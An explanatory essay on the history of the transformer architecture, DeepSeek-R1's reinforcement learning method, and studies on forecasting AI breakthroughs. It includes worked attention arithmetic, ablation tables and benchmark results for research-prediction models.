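Suppose the network is computing the new list for "herself" in the sentence "Mary hurt herself", and the query for "herself" is (2, 0, 2, 0). This query has four entries, so the network divides each dot product by √4 = 2.

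| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| herself | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The three powers are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weight for "Mary" is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.245 × (1, 1), or about (0.91, 0.34). Two thirds of the weight falls on "Mary", so the new list for "herself" carries information about who got hurt.

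These numbers are invented, but Vaswani and colleagues found something similar in a trained network, where two sets of attention weights appeared to link "its" to the noun it stood for.

### One full block

The transformer runs eight of these calculations side by side, called attention heads. Each head has its own weights for making queries, keys and values, so one can link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their objects. A word's list has 512 numbers, but each head works with only 64, so eight heads need about as much arithmetic as one full-size head. The network then joins the eight results end to end into a list of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another table of weights.

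After attention, a small fully connected network processes each word separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, applies ReLU, the type of neuron AlexNet used, and shrinks the result back to 512.

Attention and the small network each use the same formula, LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). Adding the input x to the sublayer's output is called a residual connection. If f is the sublayer, the slope of x + f(x) is 1 + f′(x), so the training signal passes through at full strength even where f′(x) is close to zero. Layer normalisation then rescales each word's numbers to a standard average and spread, which keeps them in a range where the next step can learn.

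An encoder block consists of attention, the small network and their two wrappers. It has about 3.1 million weights, 2.1 million of them in the small network. The encoder and decoder are each a stack of six blocks, and each decoder block has an extra attention step that takes its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the encoder. Bahdanau and colleagues used attention for the same purpose.

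During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once, so the network must keep each word from using the words after it. It sets the scores of those later words to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero.

Attention also does not account for word order, since shuffling the words does not change a weighted average. The network therefore adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's numbers, with a different pattern for each position in the sentence. The base network has 65 million weights, slightly more than AlexNet's 60 million.

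### Where the parts came from

Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata had used attention within a single sequence, which they called intra-attention, in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016). Their network was still an LSTM. The transformer's other parts also had recent sources.

| Part | Origin | Job in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | two groups working on translation, 2014 | overall layout |
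| Attention between sentences | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | links the translation to the original |
| Attention within a sequence | *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, 2016 | links words of the same sentence |
| Residual connections | Kaiming He's group, 2015, for image recognition | carry the training signal through many layers |
| Layer normalisation | Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton, 2016 | keeps numbers in a standard range |
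| Subword units | Rico Sennrich's group, 2015, for translation | split rare words into pieces |
| Adam | Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, 2014 | adjusts the step size for each weight |
| Dropout | Hinton's group, 2012 | reduces overfitting |

Subword units solved a problem that had limited the 2014 translator. Its vocabulary contained only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, and it replaced every other word with a marker for "unknown". It scored 34.16 on sentences without unknown words and 26.75 on all sentences, although sentences made of common words may also be easier to translate. With subword units, a vocabulary of about 37,000 pieces can form almost any word.

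Several of the transformer's parts came from the research that followed AlexNet. Hinton co-wrote the papers on dropout and layer normalisation, Sutskever led one of the two groups that developed the encoder-decoder design, and the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest used residual connections.

### What was new

Vaswani and colleagues made three main changes, the most important of which was to remove recurrence. They claimed to have the first model that relied entirely on attention within sequences, without recurrent or convolutional networks, but limited the claim to tasks such as translation, which turn one sequence into another. In 2016, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues had already used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed the idea behind the transformer.

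Other groups were also trying to do without recurrence. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), by Jonas Gehring and colleagues, appeared a month before the transformer and used convolution for the whole translator. Its translator beat the winning English-to-Romanian entry from a 2016 contest, which used recurrence with attention, by 1.9 BLEU points. By the spring of 2017 it was clear that translation did not need recurrence, but not yet clear that attention could replace it.

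The next change was to run several attention heads in parallel. A single head averages all the information relevant to a word into one result, which can blur different kinds of information together.

The last change was to divide the dot products by √dₖ. If the entries of a query and a key are random with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a dot product over 64 entries has a variance of 64 and a typical size of 8. When two words' scores differ by 8, softmax gives one of them 99.97% of the weight, and the slope of softmax there is about 0.0003, so almost no training signal gets through. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the difference to 1, which changes the weights to 73% and 27% and raises the slope to about 0.2.

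Glorot and Bengio solved a similar problem in 2010 by choosing starting weights that kept signals at a constant size. Vaswani and colleagues only "suspect" that small gradients explain why unscaled attention does badly with long vectors, and they reported no run without the scaling.

### Why the design suits a GPU

A recurrent network cannot compute the summary after word 50 until it has the summary after word 49. A GPU can process many sentences at once, but it has to process the words within each sentence in order, and memory limits how many long sentences it can hold at once. Attention scores don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute the scores for all pairs of words together by multiplying two tables of numbers.

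Vaswani and colleagues compared the two for a sentence of n words with d numbers per word:

| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps that must run in order | Steps between the two most distant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Attention | n² × d | 1 | 1 |

For a 50-word sentence and 512 numbers per word, this comes to about 13 million multiplications for the recurrent layer and 1.3 million for attention. The attention figure is too low because it leaves out the multiplications that make the queries, keys and values, which also grow as n × d². Attention also loses its advantage on long texts. At 5,000 words, its n² × d is about ten times the recurrent figure.

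The last column matters because gradients can vanish as they pass through many steps. In a recurrent network, a training signal from word 50 passes through 49 updates to reach word 1, while in the transformer it can get there through a single attention step.

The choice of attention formula also depended on the hardware. The 2014 scoring network needs about as much arithmetic as a dot product, but Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product because optimised code for matrix multiplication made it much faster. This supports Hooker's argument that ideas succeed partly by suiting the available chips. The argument applies mainly to training, though, since a trained transformer still produces its translation one word at a time.

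### What it scored

The team trained every translation model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base version took 12 hours, and the big version, with 213 million weights, took three and a half days.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute, English–German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional translator, 2017 | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
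| Best earlier single network on both pairs, 2017 | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Several convolutional translators, averaged | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English to German, the base transformer beat every earlier system with about a third of the compute of the least compute-intensive rival in the results table. On English to French, it did worse than all of them. The big transformer's English-to-French BLEU score is 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the text of the results section. Only the higher score beats the ensemble of convolutional models.

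The base transformer used about seven times AlexNet's training compute. The real gap is probably smaller, because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the chips' estimated speed, while the AlexNet estimate counts only the arithmetic the network needed.

The team also changed one setting of the base network at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of sentences.

| Change to the base network | BLEU | Weights (millions) |
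|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 65 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 | 65 |
| Thirty-two heads | 25.4 | 65 |
| Queries and keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | 58 |
| Two blocks each in the encoder and decoder instead of six | 23.7 | 36 |
| Eight blocks | 25.5 | 80 |
| Small network half as wide | 25.4 | 53 |
| Small network twice as wide | 26.2 | 90 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | 65 |
| Learned position patterns instead of sine and cosine | 25.7 | 65 |
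| Big version | 26.4 | 213 |

Using eight heads instead of one added 0.9 points, and dropout, a part from 2012, added 1.2. The base transformer led the best earlier single network by 1.3 points on English to German. If these effects carried over to the test sentences, removing either one alone would have left it with a small lead.

The table includes no runs that remove residual connections or layer normalisation, and none that put recurrence back while keeping everything else. Like the AlexNet paper, it therefore cannot show which parts were essential or which were complementary.

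### Compared with 2012

The parts specific to the transformer were much newer in 2017 than backpropagation and convolution had been in 2012. In June 2017, attention was less than three years old and layer normalisation was about one. The claim that the parts had existed for decades is therefore wrong for the transformer, unless it refers to backpropagation, ReLU and GPUs, which every neural network of the time could use.

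The limiting part was also different. In their compute estimates, Vaswani and colleagues rated the K40, an older chip, at 3.7 trillion operations a second and the P100 at 9.5 trillion. At those rates, eight K40s would have needed about 31 hours to train the base network and nine days to train the big one. Nvidia was selling the K40 by 2014, and the team used that year's standard collections of translated sentences. A laboratory could therefore have had the chips and the data three years earlier, but it would have lacked attention, which appeared in September 2014, and the later methods for training deep networks.

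This is a fairly good case that new methods were needed, but it is weaker because nobody reported how well a transformer would have done with only the methods of 2014. Researchers may also have kept recurrence because they believed it was natural for language, since people read and hear words in order. A researcher who already had attention could have tried removing recurrence sooner.

The transformer also needed more invention than AlexNet, so recombination only partly describes it. The Toronto team had enlarged a known type of network. The Google team removed recurrence, around which others had built their translation systems, and found that attention, an existing part, could do the same job.

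The scaling factor and the heads were smaller changes, comparable to AlexNet's ReLU neurons. The work also took a great deal of labour, as it had in 2012. According to a note on the authors' roles, Niki Parmar designed, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants".

Translation researchers recognised the transformer's importance about as fast as vision researchers had recognised AlexNet's. By October 2018 another group had called the transformer the state-of-the-art design for translation and modified it in *Convolutional Self-Attention Network*.

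The jump in scores was less surprising than AlexNet's, however. The best single-network score on English to German had risen from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.03 in January 2017, and the transformer reached 28.4 five months later. By the method AI Impacts applied to AlexNet, the transformer was less than two months ahead of the trend, compared with 2.9 years for AlexNet. Both figures are rough because each depends on a single earlier interval.

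Vaswani and colleagues tested their transformer on one other task, marking the grammatical structure of English sentences, where it beat all but one earlier system with little tuning. They planned to extend it to images, audio and video, but did not predict that its advantage would grow with the size of the network. That growth proved important later.

### An advantage that grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text and measured how much more training compute an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same loss.

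| Where they compared the two | How many times more compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Small networks, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Larger networks, loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Typical training compute of 2017 | about 77 |
| Typical training compute of 2023 | 352 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the researchers' largest transformer had 29 million weights, less than half as many as the 2017 base network. The final row also assumes that developers sized their transformers by a 2020 rule that later work improved on.

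The extrapolation depends on how quickly each type of network improves. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the unpredictability of text that no model can remove, and fitted the rest with

excess loss = A × C^(−a)

where C is the training compute. The exponent a was 0.093 for a current transformer, 0.089 for one resembling the 2017 design and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the current transformer's excess loss falls by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. It follows that the transformer's advantage in compute grows by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase.

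Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over such a long extrapolation. The researchers estimate that all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 gave a gain of 3,360 times. If the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, that estimate would vary from 485 to 35,860 times. The researchers also found very little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the transformer's lead. But a large lead at 2017 scale agrees with two earlier studies, which put it at 20 to 50 times and about 60 times.

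If the fitted curves are right, the transformer and computing power are complementary parts. The curves give results for the four runs needed to check this, at two levels of compute that the experiments covered.

| Excess loss | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Current transformer | 2.80 | 2.26 |

More compute alone lowers the LSTM's excess loss by 0.48, and switching to the transformer alone lowers it by 0.56. Doing both lowers it by 1.10, slightly more than the 1.04 that the separate effects add up to. This complementarity is small when measured by loss but looks far larger when measured by compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that the LSTM needs a huge amount of extra compute to make up a small difference.

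Gundlach and colleagues also tested how later improvements to the transformer combine. They took a current transformer and reversed four changes made since 2017, including a new way of marking word positions and a new kind of normalisation. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but reversing all four changes together showed only a 1.33-fold improvement. The researchers call this "sub-multiplicative", which may sound as if the changes partly replace each other.

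The transformer is better described as a set of complementary parts. Each separate gain was measured by removing one change from a finished network, which counts the same joint benefit several times. In the earlier video call example, the two upgrades together add 7 points, but removing either one loses 6. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Measuring the four changes together in a different way gives 2.7 times instead of 1.33, so the effect may be weaker than it first appears.

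At small scale, the transformer was one good translator among several, and only much larger training runs could show how far ahead it would get. AlexNet's lead, by contrast, was visible at once. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the move from LSTMs to transformers.

### Reasoning models

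By 2024 the transformer had become one of the older parts that developers combined into new systems. They make reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, by combining a transformer language model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its method in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a full account of a similar system.

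DeepSeek started from a language model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion word pieces but not yet taught to answer questions. The researchers gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules rewarded an answer for being correct and for keeping its reasoning separate from its conclusion. The training method, GRPO, then compares the answers with each other:

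Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in answers with positive scores more likely and the steps in the other answers less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities.

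After 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, and it had begun to go back and correct its own steps. DeepSeek then trained a version with more readable answers, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%.

The main parts of DeepSeek's method were all older. Researchers had introduced PPO, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies, in 2017, and DeepSeek had published GRPO in 2024. In 2022 other groups had shown that language models do better when they write out their steps, and that a model can improve by training on its own correct solutions. The main novelty was that DeepSeek's first version skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples written by people before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

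Some combinations of parts failed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, describes two attempts that DeepSeek abandoned early on. One used the tree search that had helped Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo win at Go. A sentence can continue in vastly more ways than a Go position, and the researchers could not train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough. Parts that work well together in one field may therefore not do so in another. The other attempt rewarded each step of reasoning separately, but it was hard to define a step, and a model trained to judge the steps could be tricked.

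DeepSeek thought the language model was the limiting part. In early tests, models with 7 and 16 billion weights showed no meaningful gain, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size alone does not explain this, because in a later DeepSeek experiment a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on the same contest after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for a version trained in the usual way.

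*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists another 7-billion-weight model, which Xiaomi trained by reinforcement learning from its own starting model. It reached 56.4%, while DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model reached only 47.0%. What a model had already learned probably mattered as much as its size. DeepSeek says its starting model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up some of its reasoning from those answers.

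Reasoning models fit the description of AlexNet better than the transformer does. They combined known parts with little new invention, and the combination worked once the language model was good enough. DeepSeek listed the requirements as hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, which resemble the labelled pictures and GPUs of 2012. The main uncertainty is who first combined the parts and how. OpenAI's o1 came out four months before DeepSeek's paper, and without details of its training, nobody outside the company can say which parts it used or how many new ones it needed.

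## What the episode says about predicting AI breakthroughs

AlexNet, the transformer and the reasoning models of 2024 all drew on parts that researchers had already published, so a forecaster could have listed most of those parts in advance. How much the list would have helped depends on the kind of forecast. In 2009, a forecaster could have tried to predict whether a learned image recognition system would overtake the hand-designed ones, when it would happen, which design would win, or what the win would lead to. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Hinton, for example, correctly predicted in 1986 that neural networks would succeed but was wrong about the timing for more than twenty years.

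People have drawn conflicting lessons from the age of AlexNet's parts. Some think forecasters can date the next breakthrough by measuring the growth of its inputs. Others think nobody can identify the winning combination in advance. A more pessimistic group takes the age of the parts as a sign that the field has nearly used them up.

### Dating a breakthrough by its inputs

The case for dating breakthroughs has four premises:

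1. The parts of the next system exist, and researchers know what they are.
2. At any given time, one of those parts limits the whole system.
3. The limiting part grows at a rate that someone can measure.
4. Someone can estimate how far it has to grow before the system works.

If all four hold, a forecaster can extend the growth curve to the required level and read off the date. Krizhevsky and colleagues reasoned similarly when they expected faster chips and more data to be enough to improve their results. The winning ImageNet error rate fell by more than three quarters over the next three years, although better methods helped.

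But the Toronto team already had a network that worked. Researchers have to build a design before they can train it at several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

GPU speed should be the strongest case for the argument, because people measured it every year. By the earlier estimates, a 2009 card trained networks 100 to 190 times as fast as a 2006 card, which is about seven doublings. A forecaster in 2006 would have expected that speed in about 2013 if they assumed one doubling a year, or in about 2020 if they assumed one every two years. The increase took only three years because Nvidia redesigned its cards for general calculation and released CUDA.

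The supply of labelled photographs also jumped, from tens of thousands in a typical collection to millions, because Li decided to build a larger one. Extrapolating from past growth would not have predicted her decision. Nobody in 2006 could have known that the training would take 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations either, since that number depends on AlexNet's design.

The list of parts was also incomplete. Dropout appeared a few months before the 2012 contest, and attention appeared in 2014. Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that an LSTM at the typical scale of 2017 needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer to do equally well. The change in design immediately provided a gain that would have taken more than six years to reach by doubling training budgets every year.

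Measured inputs are more useful for ruling out years than for predicting the year of a breakthrough. Nobody could have trained AlexNet on a 2006 graphics card, and a forecaster who already had the design could have said so at the time. But a breakthrough can come well after it first becomes possible. AlexNet and the transformer each came about three years after chips became fast enough.

### Choosing five parts out of fifty

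A pessimist starts from the number of possible combinations. If a field has fifty known parts and a breakthrough joins five of them, the number of possible sets is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,118,760

At six days per training run, one machine would need about 35,000 years to try every set. The pessimist adds that testing complementary parts separately reveals little, so researchers can't use those tests to rank the sets. The historical record doesn't help much either, because it mostly contains the combinations that worked. If this is true, nobody can know beforehand which set to pursue.

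One of Hinton's later combinations stalled. In 2017 he was trying to improve neural networks by adding a feature of the brain. Neurons in the human cortex form vertical columns as well as flat layers, and Hinton thought the columns help people recognise an object from a new angle. He built an artificial version, which he called capsules. The journalist James Somers reported in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) that capsules had not dramatically improved the networks. "This thing just has to be right," Hinton told him, calling the poor results "a temporary annoyance".

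Somers pointed out that Hinton had been in the same position with backpropagation for nearly thirty years. A forecaster comparing backpropagation in 1995 with capsules in 2017 would have seen Hinton confidently advocating each one without convincing results. Backpropagation became the basis of the field, but capsules have not, and nine years after 2017 the leading language models use transformers. Because backpropagation took longer than that to succeed, the failure of capsules so far is only weak evidence that they won't.

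The arithmetic exaggerates the difficulty, because researchers rarely pick five parts at random and usually start from something that works and add to it. Someone who begins with a convolutional network and keeps the best addition at each step needs at most 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 = 190 trials, or about three years on one machine. AlexNet's history looks more like this kind of search, because other groups had combined most pairs of its main parts by 2010.

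The shortcut works only if each step improves the results at least slightly. Toronto's large fully connected layers made results worse until the team added dropout, so a researcher who tried the layers first would have discarded them. The transformer probably had the same problem. A 2014 translator without recurrence could not have distinguished "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" unless it also had position patterns, which encode word order.

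The odds of a random guess also depend on how many of the two million sets would have worked. If only one would, the guess has about one chance in two million, but if a thousand would, it has about one in 2,100. Gehring's group replaced recurrence with convolution a month before the transformer paper appeared, so there was more than one way to build a better translator. The pessimist has a stronger case about the exact winner than about the general kind of system that will win.

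### Old parts as a sign of exhaustion

Somers drew a different conclusion from the age of backpropagation. His argument, set out in steps, is this:

1. Almost every recent advance in AI depends on deep learning, and deep learning depends on backpropagation.
2. Backpropagation is more than thirty years old, and most of the progress since then has been engineering.
3. One idea can take a field only so far.
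4. So AI may be close to the limit of this idea, and progress may level off until someone finds another.

He suggested that AI was perhaps not at the beginning of a revolution, and added, "Maybe we're at the end of one." The article came out on 29 September 2017, about three months after the transformer paper.

Many informed people shared his doubts. Earlier that month Hinton had said of the field's reliance on backpropagation, "My view is throw it all away and start again," according to a news item reposted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Other scientists at the same conference disagreed. In December François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of a popular neural network library, said that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. The psychologist Gary Marcus opened *Deep Learning: A Critical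 Appraisal* with that remark and asked in the first section whether deep learning was approaching a wall. When the essay appeared, MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) sided with Marcus and referred readers back to Somers.

Chollet's narrower claim fits the ImageNet contest, where progress slowed after 2015. The mistake was to assume that a slowdown in two mature fields applied to the whole method. Machine translation was improving quickly at the time, and work on it produced the design that now underlies the leading language models. Developers still train those models with backpropagation.

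On this argument, an old part may have as many new uses left as a recent one. The chain rule was three centuries old when Linnainmaa found a new use for it. A part becomes more useful as people invent others to combine it with, and adding one part to a list of fifty creates 230,300 more possible sets of five. Between 2014 and 2016 alone, researchers introduced attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, all of which are used with backpropagation.

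One can reasonably read Somers as predicting only that progress would slow unless someone had a new idea, and the transformer was that idea. But this reading makes his forecast much weaker. He also advised readers who wanted the next big thing to look among people working on ideas that did not work yet, but the transformer came from a group improving translation systems that already worked well.

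### What the cases of 2012 and 2017 support

Looking back at both cases, some kinds of forecast were much more achievable than others.

| Forecast | Image recognition, 2012 | Translation, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| That something better would come | Possible. A few researchers expected neural networks to win, some of them for decades | Possible. Scores were rising, and several groups were trying to remove recurrence |
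| When | Only that it could not happen before about 2009 | Hardly. The chips and the texts were ready by 2014 |
| Which design | Largely possible by 2011, after the Swiss group's results | Partly. In spring 2017 convolution looked about as promising as attention |
| With what effects | Not before the win | Not before the win, and hardly for some time afterwards |

Every school of forecasting is weakest on the bottom row. Even after building the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues did not predict that its advantage would grow with size, and Hinton made his good forecast about scaling only after AlexNet had won.

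All these judgements rely on hindsight, which makes it easy to find the one person who turned out to be right. Tests that record the forecast before anyone knows the result are better evidence, and since 2021 several groups have built them.

### Predicting which ideas researchers will join

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) set up a way to check predictions about which AI concepts would be combined next. They extracted 64,719 concepts, such as "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers posted between 1992 and 2020. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract, and dated each link. The finished network had 17.9 million links, under 1% of the 2.1 billion possible pairs.

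The researchers then used ten competing methods to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to have a link by 2021, based on the network as it stood one, three or five years earlier. They scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a pair that later gained a link ranks above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and more than 0.995 for finding pairs that at least three papers would join.

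These figures make the methods look better at prediction than they are, because only 1 to 3% of the pairs gained a link. Suppose the share is 2%, or 200,000 pairs, and the scores of pairs with and without new links follow bell curves of equal width. A method with an AUC of 0.93 could then find 79% of the new links while wrongly accepting 10% of the other pairs. It would make about 1.14 million predictions, and 158,000 of them would be correct. That is roughly one in seven, which is still seven times better than guessing.

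Concepts that researchers often combine with others tend to be combined with new ones too, and much of the predictive skill came from this pattern. One method with no training added up the links that the two concepts already had, and it beat some of the trained models.

A method like this would not have singled out AlexNet, because it predicts only the first pairing of two concepts, and convolutional networks had already been paired with GPUs by 2006. AlexNet was new in combining several parts at once on a large problem. Link counts also do not always reflect what researchers think of an idea. "Neural network" was the best-connected concept in Krenn and colleagues' network from 2005 to 2011, when most vision researchers considered neural networks out of date.

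The larger limit, which the team acknowledged, is that predicting a link does not show whether the combination will matter. High-impact work often comes from unexpected combinations of distant fields, which a ranking of the likeliest pairs puts near the bottom.

Three years of progress in language models have made the problem easier to pose but not to solve. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of the few earlier works that had most influenced a paper, and asked them to write that paper's title and abstract. In this report's terms, the models received the parts and had to predict the combination. GPT-5 scored every answer, including its own, from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real paper.

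| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| An unrelated paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier works, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-5, given the influential works | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 as an agent that could also search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

Even when given the right parts, GPT-5 scored only 1.3 points higher than submitting one of those parts would have. The test used 2025 models, and newer ones might do better, but the result suggests that knowing the parts is a modest share of the work.

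Forecasts of ideas are difficult to score because a broad forecast is easier to fulfil. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a research community's papers up to a cutoff date and had them name up to five ideas the community would pursue next, in 624 tests across 52 topics. The older Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1 but also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues could not establish how much of the lead came from breadth. When people say they saw deep learning coming, it is similarly unclear how much of their success came from making a broad forecast.

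### Predicting which experiment will work

A more practical test is to have a forecaster predict which of two ideas will perform better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. At least one idea in every test pair came out after June 2024, when the training data of the model they used, GPT-4.1, ended. They trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers.

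On 1,585 test pairs, the system picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed at random but picked the same idea both times would score 50%.

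Twenty-five experts in language processing also judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five voting on each pair. The experts were right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Picking the most accurate expert on each topic, which nobody could have done in advance, gave 27. The system led by only a handful of pairs, so the result is better evidence that experts find the task very hard than that the system is better at it. On 35 unpublished ideas that had never been online, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

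Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got almost the same headline figure, 77.1%, from a much smaller model with 8 billion weights. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. But they divided the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the small model had already learned from other ideas of the same years, and the test measured judgement more than foresight. When they tested it on 705 pairs of ideas from outside language processing, all from 2024 or later, its score fell to 45.7% and GPT-5's to 46.0%. These lower scores are more relevant to predicting breakthroughs, which usually involve a change of period, method or both.

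The most realistic test so far uses experiments that people had paid to run. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 results from nine research settings. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours of GPU time. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would improve a given system. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated.

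| What the model could read | Average rank correlation | Same, with past results |
|---|---|---|
| Past results from the same setting | 0.506 | 0.774 |
| Past results from other settings only | 0.628 | 0.729 |

The middle column gives the score without any past results. The two rows start from different levels because they cover different sets of experiments. Past results helped far more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while low effort with past results gave 0.892.

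One of their examples shows why a part's record elsewhere can mislead. Muon is a rule for updating weights, and changes involving it had mostly helped in four of the settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a fifth system, Nanochat, by 0.018 on the team's error measure. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon and the variant replaced a rule that worked well. Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035 without seeing any past results, presumably because it took into account that Nanochat already used Muon.

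These successes concern changes to existing systems, mostly small language models with 100 to 190 million weights. The changes resemble those in the tables of the AlexNet and transformer papers, which list the effect of adding a head or removing a layer. No test required a model to choose between an established approach and a barely tried replacement.

Researchers could run that test on past breakthroughs by training a language model only on text written before 2012, describing AlexNet and the Tokyo team's Fisher-vector system to it, and asking which would win. They could ask a second model, trained on text up to early 2017, to choose among recurrence, convolution and attention. Correct, confident answers would be strong evidence that the literature contained enough information to predict the breakthroughs and that people had missed it. If the first model chose Fisher vectors, which seems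 more likely given how often neural networks had done worse than other methods on photographs, that would support the pessimist.

### Whether AI systems can search for combinations

If forecasting is hard because there are too many combinations, a machine that searches them faster might make forecasting less necessary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built this idea into a model of economic growth. A researcher who can draw on n pieces of knowledge has Z = 2ⁿ possible combinations, most of them worthless. New discoveries in each period equal

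β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

where β sets the overall scale and θ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well researchers can search. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes β × ln Z.

| Ability to search, θ | Discoveries with 10 pieces of knowledge | Discoveries with 20 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 62 | 2,046 | 33-fold |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 1,025-fold |

(The table sets β to 1.) With poor search, doubling what a researcher knows only doubles the discoveries, and the rapid growth in possible combinations is almost useless. Better search lets researchers benefit from that growth. The economists suggested that AI could help both by finding relevant knowledge and by predicting which combinations are valuable. Their formula is an assumption about how discovery works, so it can show how much AI would matter if it improved the search, but not whether it does.

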